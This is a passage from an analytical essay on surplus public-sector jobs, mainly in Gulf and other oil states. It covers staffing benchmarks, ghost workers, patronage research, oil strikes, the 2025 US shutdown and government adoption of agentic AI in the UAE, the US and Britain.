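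| Northern benchmark for the number of public jobs | Excess jobs (*Q*) | Subsidy as a share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Per resident | 20% | 31% |
| Per member of the labour force | 32% | 42% |
| Per unit of consumption | 38% | 47% |
| Per person in work | 44% | 52% |
| Per unit of output | 55% | 61% |

Benchmarks that use employment or output can make a poor region look overstaffed merely because it is poor. Suppose a richer town and a poorer town each have 10,000 residents and 500 public employees, but 4,000 people have jobs in the richer town and only 2,500 in the poorer one. Public employees then make up 12.5% of workers in the richer town and 20% in the poorer one. By the richer town's standard, 37.5% of the poorer town's public jobs are excess, even though both towns have the same number of public employees per resident.

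The per-resident benchmark avoids this problem, but its 20% excess probably still overstates the number of surplus jobs. The South had 6.1 public employees per 100 residents and the North 5.1. Education and research account for three-quarters of that difference, and the South had more children. Its classes were no smaller, with 18 pupils in primary school against 16 in the North. With as many teachers per resident as the North, the South would have had even larger classes.

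Other figures do suggest that southern offices were overstaffed or worked badly. The South needed about five times as many tax inspectors as the North to collect the same revenue, though its residents were poorer and evaded more tax. Southerners rated all ten public services in a 1993 survey lower than northerners did. Southern post offices had ten times as many workers per letter sent as northern ones, but this measure leaves out the work of delivering mail from the North. The main estimate of the subsidy doesn't rely on any of these figures.

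The North may also have had surplus employees, which would make the benchmark too generous and the estimate too low. "About half" is best read as the amount by which southern public pay exceeded what northern patterns would have produced. This excess is good evidence of redistribution, but much weaker evidence that the South could have dismissed two in five of its public employees with no noticeable effect.

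### Whether the employee exists

A payroll can include "ghost workers", who are paid but never come to work. A ghost worker may be an invented name, a dead employee whose salary a relative still collects, or a real person who stays at home and gives his supervisor part of his pay. Auditors look for ghost workers by comparing the payroll with identity records, fingerprints, bank accounts and a count of the people who turn up.

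In late 2014, Iraqi prime minister Haider al-Abadi told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 ghost soldiers in four army divisions. Abadi had recently taken office and had reason to stress the failings of the army he inherited, so the exact number may be unreliable. But if the true number was anywhere near that, Iraq's security payroll was a poor guide to how many people the state was using.

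The Iraqi case also shows that an empty post can still be one the state needs to fill. Earlier that year, Islamic State had taken Mosul from an army that was much stronger on paper than in reality. Removing ghost soldiers from the payroll would not have weakened the army, because they were already absent. But Iraq badly needed real soldiers, and the work of many of those posts was not getting done. Ghosts can therefore be a sign that officers are stealing from a state that has too few workers.

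Ghost workers on a payroll do not necessarily indicate patronage towards the people listed. If an officer invents a name and keeps the salary, no ordinary citizen has received a job in return for support. The ruler may be buying the officer's loyalty by letting him steal, in which case 500 invented names represent one beneficiary.

Audits cannot detect employees who come to work and do nothing. The civil servants Beblawi described, who thought their main duty was to be available in the office, would all pass. A strict attendance system might make the problem harder to see, because the tribal leader's son would sit at his desk from nine to two and have a perfect attendance record.

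Audits can nevertheless change how politicians hire. León and Santos (2024), in *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection*, used randomised audits in Brazil to separate the effect of an audit from the reasons a government might be audited. They found that audits improved the quality of public employees, partly by reducing patronage. They attribute the rest of the improvement to politicians trying harder to perform well and recruit good people.

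### Patronage employees who do useful work

The main objection to using any of these signs as evidence of surplus jobs is that people hired through patronage may do necessary work, and may even do it well. These tests would flag a water engineer who got his post through his family but miss a typist whose work is now done by software.

Toral (2024) argues in *How Patronage Delivers* that political appointment can make officials more effective. A school head who owes her job to the mayor can call him when the roof leaks. The mayor can more easily find out what is happening in her school, and reward or dismiss her according to the results. They may also trust each other and want the same things. Toral tested this argument in Brazilian municipalities with two natural experiments, surveys of officials and politicians, and long interviews. He claims that patronage improves services in some conditions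 but not always, since the same closeness can help a mayor and his appointees steal.

In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco studied what happens in Brazil when a different party wins control of local government. Colonnelli and colleagues summarise an earlier draft as finding that pupils' test scores fell while less competent people replaced education staff.

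Both findings can be true. An appointee may work well with the mayor who chose her, and pupils may still suffer when his successor replaces her. A fair assessment of patronage would have to include both the good years and the disruption that follows. On Toral's account, we should expect some disruption, because the connections that made an official effective lose their value when her patron leaves.

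The damage patronage did to pupils is evidence that many patronage jobs in Brazilian schools are functional and that the state needs the employees who hold them. If the departing staff had been surplus, replacing them should have made no difference to test scores, unless the newcomers actively got in the way.

The British governors seem to contradict Toral, since they performed worse under ministers to whom they were connected. Xu has a simple model that can account for both results. An official chooses his effort, *e*, according to

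*e* = *θβV*′

where *θ* is his ability, *β* is how much he cares about the future, and *V*′ is how much better results would improve his career. If a patron promotes his friends whatever they do, *V*′ is close to zero for them and they take it easy. If he rewards his friends for good results more reliably than he rewards strangers, *V*′ is higher for them and they work harder. A Brazilian mayor who wants re-election has a reason to care whether the schools are good. A minister in London, thousands of miles from the colony and likely to leave office within a few years, had less reason to care about its customs revenue.

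Patronage can matter for citizens' leverage even when the job is functional. Suppose a state needs 1,000 school heads, and mayors can dismiss any of them at will. The state depends on their labour as much as if they had permanent contracts, but each takes a greater risk by refusing an order. The monitoring and sanctions that make Toral's appointees more responsive to politicians would also make it harder for them to object to what politicians want. Such objections are one of the protections Kulveit and colleagues hope human officials provide.

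### Would this work in the Gulf?

The Brazilian method depends on rival patrons because it compares people who backed the winner of a close election with people who backed the loser. Gulf monarchies have no equivalent. Kuwait held competitive elections until the emir dissolved parliament in 2024, but they never decided who ruled, and parties were not legal. Where most citizens who want a public job get one, personal ties can't much affect whether a person is hired, though they may greatly affect which post that person gets.

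Xu's approach would therefore suit the Gulf better. Ministers there change, so researchers could check whether officials from a minister's family, tribe or school move to better posts when he arrives and to worse ones when he leaves. Elections in Britain brought in new ministers for reasons that had little to do with any particular governor, but a Gulf ruler might choose a minister because of his following in the ministry. Researchers would then have trouble telling the effect of the new minister from the effect of whatever made the ruler appoint him.

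Hiring dates could also help identify patronage jobs. If the Saudi government published its 2012 hires by month and district, researchers could see whether the jobs went to places where people had protested. Payroll audits would work under any political system and be easier in a country like Kuwait, which already has a population register.

The greater obstacle is getting access to the records, because governments that use jobs to secure support have little reason to release data that would reveal it. In Brazil, employers report formal jobs to the labour ministry, and the electoral court publishes candidates' and donors' records with their tax numbers, so researchers can link the two. Economists do not seem to have published comparable work on Gulf or Iraqi personnel records, even in 2025 and 2026.

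Iraq resembles Brazil more than the Gulf monarchies do, because it has competitive elections and its parties divide the ministries among themselves. Researchers with the right records could follow what happens to each party's supporters when a ministry passes from one party to another. But Iraqi coalitions usually include most of the large parties, so a party that loses the health ministry may gain the transport ministry and move its supporters there. Researchers who studied only the health ministry would then count many dismissals, even if most of those employees had moved to the transport ministry.

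## What do strikes, shutdowns and staffing norms reveal about which jobs are needed?

When public employees stay away from work, the state finds out what it loses without them. If a tax office collects as much revenue with half its staff at home, the absent half probably held surplus jobs. If a city's taps run dry when the waterworks staff walk out, the city depended on them. This test doesn't depend on how people got their posts, so it can identify a properly hired typist who has nothing to do, or an engineer who was hired through connections but is needed. Hiring records would be misleading in both cases.

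A partial walkout reveals more about which jobs are needed than a complete one. If ten clerks share work that six could do, a strike by all ten closes the office and makes every job look needed. If only four strike, the other six keep up with the work, which shows that the office has more clerks than it needs.

### Oil strikes in Iran, Venezuela and Kuwait

Few people produce an oil state's income, so a small group should be able to cut it off. Strikers did this in Iran in 1978, in Venezuela in 2002–03 and in Kuwait in April 2016. The Iranian figures in the table come mainly from Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, the Venezuelan ones from Fortune and Inter Press Service (2003), and the Kuwaiti ones from Anderson's *Kuwait lost up to $200m during oil strike* (2016).

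| | Iran | Venezuela | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strikers** | 37,000 | About 35,000 of the state oil company's 40,000 employees, by the strikers' account | Thousands of the country's 20,000 oil workers |
| **Barrels a day before the strike** | 6 million | About 3 million | About 3 million |
| **Barrels a day at the lowest point** | 1.5 million | 25,000 to 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| **Duration** | About two weeks in November, with a new slowdown in December | About two months | Three days |
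| **Cost** | About $60 million a day | About $10 billion, including other sectors | $175–200 million |
| **Outcome** | The shah left the country in January 1979 | The president stayed and about 18,000 employees lost their jobs | The workers returned without a known deal |

Iran's striking oil workers cut output by three-quarters in 1978, though they were only about 1% of the 3.54 million workers counted in Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Each striker cost the government roughly $1,600 a day in lost revenue. By 13 November, many had gone back to work to collect a 22% pay rise and avoid dismissal, according to UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978). But in December a new slowdown immediately cut output by a third, according to The Harvard Crimson (1978).

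The oil workers' strike is an imperfect test of Iran's need for its own citizens, because foreign oil workers were leaving at the same time. A newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes contractors getting their staff out as fast as they could. Industry sources expected that restoring full production would take five or six weeks even if the strike ended, partly because the foreigners had gone. Others also helped the oil workers bring down the shah. Huge crowds were demonstrating against him, and 11,000 striking Iran Air employees had grounded all 162 of the airline's daily flights.

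Venezuela's strike began partly as a protest against patronage. President Hugo Chávez had dismissed experienced executives of the state oil company, PDVSA, and replaced them with political allies (Fortune, 2026). His opponents wanted to force him from office, and they expected a stoppage at PDVSA to do it quickly because the company supplied half of the government's revenue. Production collapsed. Strikers speaking in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (2003) put the low point at 340,000 barrels a day, while independent analysts put it at about 500,000.

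Chávez held out and replaced the strikers. PDVSA brought in retired employees, students, soldiers and people from nearby communities, and hired 5,000 new staff, according to Hart Energy. By February 2003 the government claimed output of 1.9 million barrels a day, about 60% of the level before the strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* noted that the recovery was faster than many analysts had expected. Anyone who ended the absence test then might have concluded that PDVSA could easily do without thousands of its employees.

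The longer record suggests that PDVSA needed many of the workers it dismissed. They included 75% of the company's engineers, 70% of its research scientists and half of its refinery employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Oil Workers Moving On*. By 2005 PDVSA's output was still below its late 2002 level, and some of its former specialists were working in Saudi Arabia. During the strike, managers had warned Fortune's reporter that the country would lose the expertise it needed to maintain production.

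The slow recovery may have had causes other than lost expertise. In BNamericas' *Minister*, PDVSA's president put the company's losses and damage at 12.8 billion dollars and blamed sabotage. He had an interest in blaming the strikers, but some old wells need constant injections of water, steam or gas. A long stoppage can harm them regardless of who returns to work. With each year after 2003, it also becomes harder to separate the dismissals' effect on production from that of other government decisions.

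Oil workers in Kuwait struck on 17 April 2016 against a plan to put them on a new public pay scale that would have cut their pay and benefits. Production fell by about 60%, and refining fell from 930,000 barrels a day to 520,000, according to Al Bawaba's *Kuwait’s oil and gas workers end strike*. DW's *Kuwait oil and gas strike over* (2016) reports that output had recovered to 1.5 million barrels by the third day, while the strike continued. The union called the strike off that evening in honour of the emir. It claimed to have shown its "ability to affect the production process", but the government had not yet decided on the workers' pay.

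The Kuwaiti government could wait because it had 12 million barrels in storage and kept exporting. At the lowest rate of production, the stored oil would have covered the shortfall for about a week. Kuwait lost more than half its production for part of a week, but a researcher with monthly data might not notice. S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Pumped 32.52 Million Barrels of Crude Oil Per Day in April* (2016) gives Kuwait's average for the month as 2.68 million barrels a day, only 100,000 less than in March.

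Absences from Kuwait's government offices have been larger than the oil strike but much less dramatic. The National's *30,000 Kuwaiti government employees skip work to extend Eid* reports that more than 30,000 of the country's 363,000 government employees skipped two working days after one Eid holiday. That was one and a half times as many people as the whole oil industry employed during the strike. At the main ministries complex, 40% of employees were absent. The cabinet has treated such absences as a discipline problem, and Kuwait Times' *Kuwait plans to crack down on public sector absenteeism* reports a plan to tie bonuses to attendance. The absences fit the view that many of these employees had little to do, but people also take unauthorised days off when the office is quiet and their work can wait until Sunday.

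The people who can stop the work therefore have the leverage, and they may be a small part of the payroll. How much they can win depends on how long the state can manage without them. Kuwait had stocks for about a week, and the strike lasted three days. In Venezuela, strikers shut down most of the economy's main industry. They lost their jobs because the government survived two months of lost revenue and found substitutes, at great cost. In Iran, the stoppages came while the shah was also losing control of the streets. Even employees who are very hard to replace can lose a dispute with a ruler willing to accept lower output for years.

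### The American shutdown of 2025

A shutdown of the United States government began on 1 October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on funding, and lasted 43 days. Agencies without funding furloughed many of their employees, sending them home without pay. "Excepted" employees, who protect life and property or shut down an agency's operations in an orderly way, had to keep working, also without pay (Congressional Budget Office [CBO], 2025). The office expected about 750,000 employees to be on furlough each day, with combined daily pay of about $400 million (PBS, *750,000 federal employees could be furloughed daily in shutdown, CBO estimates*, 2025).

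The legal test for a furlough is whether work can lawfully continue without funding, so those 750,000 jobs should not be counted as surplus. The number of staff to be furloughed can change greatly without a comparable change in the need for their work. Partnership for Public Service's *How the Federal Workforce is Impacted During a Government Shutdown (2025 Update)* (2025) reports that in 2023 the Treasury planned to furlough over 60% of its staff in a shutdown, but in 2025 only about 2%. Tax service employees could keep working in 2025, at least at first, because a 2022 law had given the service separate money.

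Each agency also decides which of its employees are excepted, according to Axios' *750K federal workers risk furloughs in government shutdown, CBO estimates* (2025). A cautious manager can keep more people at work than the agency needs, while one who wants voters to notice the shutdown can close a popular service. The Trump administration tried to make some of the absences permanent. On 10 October it sent layoff notices to thousands of employees at seven agencies, according to the Economic Policy Institute, but a judge temporarily stopped further layoffs five days later. Ten days without a food inspector or a grants officer would have been far too short to show that either job was unnecessary.

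Records of which furloughed employees agencies recalled, and when, would be better evidence than the original lists because they would show how long different kinds of work can wait. The Congressional Budget Office expected agencies to recall some furloughed employees as the shutdown went on, and to furlough others who had at first stayed at work. If an agency recalls an accountant in the third week, her work could probably wait two weeks but not three.

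The shutdown's economic cost also doesn't show which jobs are functional and which are surplus. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that hours not worked would permanently cost the country between 7 and 14 billion dollars of GDP, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. But most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them largely by what they cost to produce. Measured GDP therefore falls when employees are furloughed, even if they would have done nothing at work.

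The employees with the most leverage were among those who had to stay at work. In November the aviation regulator ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports, citing a shortage of air traffic controllers, who had gone unpaid for weeks. Fewer than 15,000 of the more than two million federal civilian employees are controllers.

### Gulf offices during the war of 2026

Kuwait and Bahrain kept many of their office employees at home for about two months in 2026, which looks like the right kind of test of whether Gulf governments need everyone on their payrolls. The pandemic had already closed most government offices in the region in 2020, but lockdowns also shut shops, schools and airports, so a ministry that kept up with its work that spring may have had less to do.

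The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran attacked cities and energy facilities in the Gulf. Ata's *Kuwait limits on-site government workforce to 30% amid regional tensions* reports that from 2 March, each government body in Kuwait could have at most 30% of its staff on site. Agencies could rotate their employees, let them work from home, or ask permission to exceed the limit. Time at home counted as time worked. According to ARY News' *Iran War* (2026), Kuwait's food authority divided its staff into three groups that each came in for one day and then had two days off, while department directors had to attend every day.

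On 24 March the government also cut the working day from seven hours to six, according to Kuwait News. An office that kept to both limits would have had about 26% of its normal staff hours on site. Some ministries brought more people back in April, and all returned to full attendance on 3 May, about nine weeks after the attendance limit began. Bahrain's government employees worked at 50% capacity from 1 March until 26 April, according to The Media Line's *Gulf States Gradually Reopen After Months of War-Related Disruption*.

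Kuwaiti officials said services continued without interruption. Kuwait News reported on 3 March that the managers of Sahel, the government's app for public services, had told the state news agency that everything on it was working normally. In April an official at the electricity and water ministry said its customer centres had stayed open throughout, with more people using the website, app and call centre, according to ARY News' *No hiccups in power, water in Kuwait* (2026).

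If these claims are accurate, the Kuwaiti state can get by for two months with far fewer people in its offices. That would be striking in a country where the government employs about four in five working citizens. But the claims come from the people responsible for the services, and they do not include counts of finished cases. An app can accept an application long before anyone processes it. Many of the employees missing from the offices may also have been working from home. Demand for services had changed too, since Kuwait's airport was closed for nearly two months and schools had moved some of their teaching online.

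The exemptions are better evidence of which jobs are needed than the official assurances. The limit did not apply to shift workers, who would normally include hospital nurses and the operators of power and desalination plants. Managers applied it mainly to people with ordinary office hours. When its offices were in danger, the Kuwaiti government acted as if it could not do without its shift workers for even a day. Some of those workers are foreigners, so their exemption is only partly evidence of dependence on citizens.

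The government also kept recruiting. People Matters reports that the Civil Service Commission told its latest nominees to report to their new employers on 3 May, the day everybody else came back. Some may have been filling real gaps, but two months of working with a fraction of the usual staff seems unlikely to have had much influence on how many people the government thought it should hire.

To turn the episode into a proper absence test, researchers would need the number of applications each office received and completed per week, the hours employees worked at home, and the backlog on 3 May. Offices that handle cases on computers should already have most of this information.

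### Work that can wait for months

Nine weeks is too short to show whether many jobs are needed. Parents notice by the next morning if a school loses its teachers, but nobody may notice for years if a water company stops replacing old pipes, although the pipes will eventually burst. The harm from losing auditors, vaccine planners or people who train engineers is also slow to appear. An absence test would wrongly classify all these workers as surplus unless it lasted until the damage appeared, and no government should run it that long.

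Some employees are valuable only on rare occasions. A town could send its firefighters home for a week, have no fires, and conclude that it did not need them. Colleagues can also hide the effect of an absence by working late or postponing leave. A hospital may treat as many patients as usual during a short strike by cancelling training and asking the remaining doctors to work double shifts, but it could not do this all year.

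These errors mostly make jobs look less necessary than they are, so a short absence can give a lower bound on the number of functional jobs. If work falls behind when attendance drops below a certain level, the state needs at least that many people, and probably more counting work that takes longer to fall behind.

### Staffing norms

Staffing norms offer a way to judge which jobs are needed without a strike or shutdown. A norm is a standard ratio of staff to work, such as pupils per teacher, patients per nurse or cases per clerk. Analysts usually take the ratio from similar services elsewhere, much as Alesina and colleagues applied northern Italy's to the South. If other countries need one clerk for every 500 permits, an office that issues 100,000 permits should need about 200 clerks, and one with 350 would have 150 too many by that standard.

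Another method, which the World Health Organization uses to plan clinics, calculates the ratio from the time each task takes. Suppose a nurse has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays and training, and a visit takes 20 minutes. She can handle 4,800 visits a year, so a clinic with 24,000 visits needs five nurses. This method doesn't depend on staffing abroad, but somebody has to decide how long a visit should take, and staff who know their jobs depend on the answer may work slowly while being timed.

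Staffing ratios from other countries usually overstate how many people a service needs, because offices there have surplus employees too. They can also understate it. A scattered population needs more schools for the same number of pupils, and an older one needs more nurses. If the law requires three officials to approve a permit that one official approves elsewhere, all three are needed to issue it, even if two of them add nothing to its quality.

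Norms should be applied to each service separately. The Times Kuwait quotes the economist Jassim Al-Saadoun as saying that most Kuwaiti ministries have too many citizens who are practically idle all day, but that teaching, medicine and nursing are short of nationals. He gives no count of idle staff, but if he is right, a comparison of total payrolls would understate the number of surplus jobs, because a hundred missing nurses would cancel out a hundred unneeded clerks.

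### Bounds for an invented ministry

An absence test that gives too low a figure and a staffing norm that gives too high a figure can be useful together. The table compares the 10,000 employees of an invented ministry with the number that similar ministries abroad would employ to do the same amount of work.

| Work | Employees | Cases a year | Cases per employee abroad | Employees by the foreign norm |
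|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Benefit claims | 2,500 | 600,000 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Safety inspections | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Personnel, accounts and computing | 2,500 | | One employee for every three in the other services | 1,500 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | | **6,000** |

A war then keeps most of the staff at home for nine weeks. The ministry suspends inspections and brings in 3,000 people to handle permits, claims and the support work for both. The rest of the staff can't work from home, and the public sends in as many applications as usual. With 3,000 people at work, the ministry finishes every case on time. When illness cuts attendance to 2,500 for one week, a backlog starts to grow.

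The ministry therefore needs more than 2,500 people, provided that its managers called in the right ones. It may need many more than 3,000, because nobody was inspecting buildings or training new staff. If the foreign ministries are no leaner than they have to be, 6,000 is a reasonable upper bound. With *F* as the number of functional jobs,

2,500 < *F* ≤ 6,000

In a ministry with 10,000 employees, at least 4,000 jobs, and perhaps nearly 7,500, are surplus. The range is wide, but the ministry needs at most 6,000 people.

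Better evidence could narrow the range. If the absence continued for a year, accidents increased, and the ministry had to recall 600 inspectors, the lower bound would rise to 3,100. If a study of the foreign ministries then found that a tenth of their jobs were surplus, the upper bound would fall to 5,400.

The upper bound is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. If a permit takes twice as long in this ministry because the law requires more checks, permits need 4,000 employees instead of 2,000. The three front-line services then need 6,500, and adding one support employee for every three of them brings the total to almost 8,700. Abolishing the checks would bring the total back to 6,000. The ministry depends on the extra employees while the law stands, but a government could end that dependence just by changing the law.

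These bounds cover everyone who works at the ministry, so if foreigners hold 1,000 of the functional jobs, the range for citizens is 1,500 to 5,000. The bounds also treat every functional job alike, which the oil strikes suggest is unwise. Suppose only 40 people, all computing staff, can run the system that pays benefits. They are less than 1% of the ministry's employees, but if they walked out, payments on all 600,000 claims would stop. The ministry could ignore a strike by 1,000 surplus permit clerks, but it might have to give those 40 people most of what they asked for, at least until it had trained replacements.

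## How far have governments handed administrative work to AI?

A staffing norm assumes that each case takes a certain amount of staff time. If software could handle cases from start to finish, an office that needs 200 clerks today might need 20. The UAE, a Gulf oil state, has publicly promised to automate on a large scale.

### The UAE's plan for half its federal government

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions with little or no human involvement at each step. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as wanting it for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The plan covers federal ministries and agencies. Abu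 Dhabi, Dubai and the other emirates have their own governments, whose AI programmes account for most of the results so far.

The federal work had barely started by 12 May, when the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said his team was identifying what it would need to reach 50%, according to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). Later that month the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives four categories of services (for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but does not name the services. The cabinet also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits.

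On 20 May the UAE government launched its first four AI agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. As The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them, they mostly help people who are already doing the work. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the customer.

In late November the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform where ministries can build and run AI agents, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The cabinet also told every federal body to connect its services to Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for government services in their own words. Mira will focus first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE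 unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

| | Target | Reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal sectors, services and operations** | 50% on agentic AI by 2028 | Four agents launched, but no percentage announced |
| **Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and Presidential Court** | 75% within two years | No percentage announced |
| **Time needed for government operations** | At least 50% less | No figure announced |
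| **Staff training** | 80,000 employees | Half of federal employees by October, with the rest due by August 2027 |
| **Mira** | Available to all users from March 2027 | Launch plan approved |

Training is the only target in the table with substantial progress. It measures preparation for using AI, and an employee who has finished a course may still handle every case as before.

The UAE government has moved quickly partly because it sees itself as competing with other governments. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told officials in May that governments which fall behind risk "a widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues predicted this kind of pressure from rivals, though a minister promoting his own programme would probably mention competition anyway.

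### What counts towards the 50%?

The government does not seem to have published a rule for counting the 50%. Its official page for the public, *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), repeats the target without explaining what has to change before a service counts. Under the May framework, a team in each ministry sets the ministry's targets and chooses the indicators for judging them. Sheikh Mohammed has said that he will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives ministers good reason to choose indicators that are easy to satisfy.

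The wording of the target has become less demanding too. In April the aim was autonomous execution and decision-making, but the November strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". A ministry could meet the later version by giving each clerk an AI assistant, and the state would still need the clerks to decide every case. The change in wording may just be loose drafting.

In October, Al Olama explained how the government arrived at its figure. Officials mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, but thought the risk of a mistake was too high in the rest, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. If the target is a share of services, it therefore amounts to about five-sevenths of those the government considers suitable. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions,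 so the government should eventually have detailed records of what its agents do.

Al Olama said in Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) that no agent may make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood. If the government keeps to this, human officials will still make many of the decisions for which Kulveit and colleagues think human judgement matters most. The rule is hard to reconcile with Mira's early focus on work permits, since few official decisions affect a foreign worker's livelihood more. Perhaps Mira will collect the documents and leave the decision to an official.

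Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services, or 76%, AI-enhanced and autonomous in less than 90 days, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Its system for reconciling payments supports 13 of the 16, so one piece of software apparently accounts for most of the 76%. Matching payments to accounts may have occupied many people, but each of those services probably involves other steps, and the percentage doesn't show whether people or software carry them out.

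### Abu Dhabi's 280,000 hours

None of the UAE's main announcements about the plan mentions job cuts. Al Gergawi said in June that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable" (TradeArabia, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). Abdullah Al Falasi, who heads Dubai's government personnel department, said that AI "cannot replace human judgement" (Gulf News, *Dubai leads debate on future of work*). In its April announcement, the government promised lower operating costs but did not say whether the savings would come from employing fewer people.

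In October, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement said that AI lets employees redirect around 280,000 hours a year from routine processing to complex cases. Khaleej Times' *'What changes on Monday morning?'* (2026) notes that these hours do not represent job cuts or cash savings, and that the department did not say which services were involved.

The 280,000 redirected hours equal a year's work for about 156 full-time employees, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. That averages about nine hours, or 0.5% of the working year, for each of the 30,000 employees Abu Dhabi says it has trained in AI. The savings may be concentrated in a few offices, where they could matter a great deal, but they are small for a government that wants to be "AI-native" by 2027.

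They look even smaller beside the state news agency's report that TAMM, the emirate's platform for public services, processes 95% of requests using AI. Both figures could be right, because AI might read the form attached to nearly every request while officials still do most of the work that follows. Some services do seem to need little human help. TAMM renews certain licences automatically before they expire, and in July the emirate of Ajman announced that an AI agent had completed its first renewal of a trade licence. But the 280,000 hours are more informative than the 95% figure about how much a state needs its staff.

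Public employers in the UAE still planned to hire in June 2026, as did those in finance and health care, according to a survey of 546 employers by the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup, reported by Semafor. Overall, the share of companies planning to cut staff had risen from 7% to 25% in three months, and those companies mostly blamed geopolitics and economic uncertainty. The survey measured plans rather than actual hires, and the UAE does not publish consistent labour market data to check them against. The results also don't show whether the new employees would be citizens. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that public employers expected AI to shrink their payrolls soon.

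### Federal job cuts in the United States

The United States has cut its federal workforce sharply, with little evidence that AI took over the work. UA.News' *US federal workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*, which summarises a Fortune article, cites Office of Personnel Management data showing that federal agencies had over 258,000 fewer positions by November 2026 than in January 2025. A government watchdog put the fall during 2025 alone at nearly 256,000, or 11.3%, according to Rowland (2026), in *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*.

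Those totals suggest that the cuts had almost stopped by 2026, but the Fortune summary also mentions a fall of 42,000 in that year, so the figures can't all come from the same count. Another commonly cited total, 2.68 million employees in September 2026, includes the Postal Service. The watchdog's figures imply a workforce of only about 2.3 million at the start of 2025, so they probably leave out postal workers.

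The official data have also become harder to check. Heckman (2026) reports in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that by 1 December OPM had disabled two public dashboards while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access. OPM's *Workforce Changes* warns that the War Department's September figures are incomplete.

How the administration made the cuts is the best reason to doubt that AI replaced the work. It offered employees months of paid leave if they resigned, and about a third of those who left in 2025 took the offer, according to Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here’s What the Record Shows It Cost*, a newsletter article that cites official reports. Within two months, the new Department of Government Efficiency had dismissed more than 24,000 recently hired employees at 18 agencies. Other employees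 left when they had to return to the office. These methods mostly selected people who were new or willing to leave, whereas a government replacing people with software would have chosen posts whose tasks the software could do.

The government has also set up a programme, US Tech Force, to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists to bring AI into its agencies. If it had meant AI to do the departing employees' work, it would presumably have hired the engineers first. Some agencies have surely used AI to cope with fewer staff, but the staffing figures cannot show how much work AI now does.

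Alternatively, many of the jobs may have been surplus. *It can be done*, a Times Leader editorial that welcomes the cuts, asks readers whether they noticed them, assumes that most did not, and takes this as a sign of major inefficiency. Whether readers noticed is a very weak test of whether the jobs were needed, since much of the harm would be slow to appear.

After floods in Texas in July 2025, as many as 84% of calls to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's helpline went unanswered, and average waits peaked at about an hour. Earlier that year, as calls were returning to normal levels, the agency had halved the extra staff and other support it kept for busy periods. The newsletter checked 12 failures of federal services since January 2025 against official records and found that the records linked only two to lost capacity, this one and the tax service's handling of paper returns. Two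 cases in almost two years is not many, but official reports seldom trace a failure to a particular cut.

The government has also decided that it no longer wants some of the work done. The Department of Education has shrunk by 40%, and the president wants to abolish it. An official there may have been busy and competent until the government ended the grant she administered, which removed the need for her work without software replacing her.

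Elsewhere the government is trying to hire again. In November 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told university students, "We are begging people to come." His department had hired more than 2,000 air traffic controllers but still had about 4,000 fewer staff in total than before Trump took office. In the commentary *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, Akram (2026) argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

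### British trials of AI assistants

Britain has tested how much time AI saves officials. In the largest trial, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations spent three months in late 2024 using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts text and summarises documents and meetings. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure is based on users' estimates, and people who enjoy a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves.

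If the reported saving of 26 minutes a day is accurate, 20,000 people would save 1.9 million hours over 220 working days, the work of about 1,060 full-time employees. But the government could not have cut 1,060 jobs as a result, because the time was saved in small amounts across 20,000 jobs. Someone who finishes a report 26 minutes early may check it again, start on something else or take a longer break.

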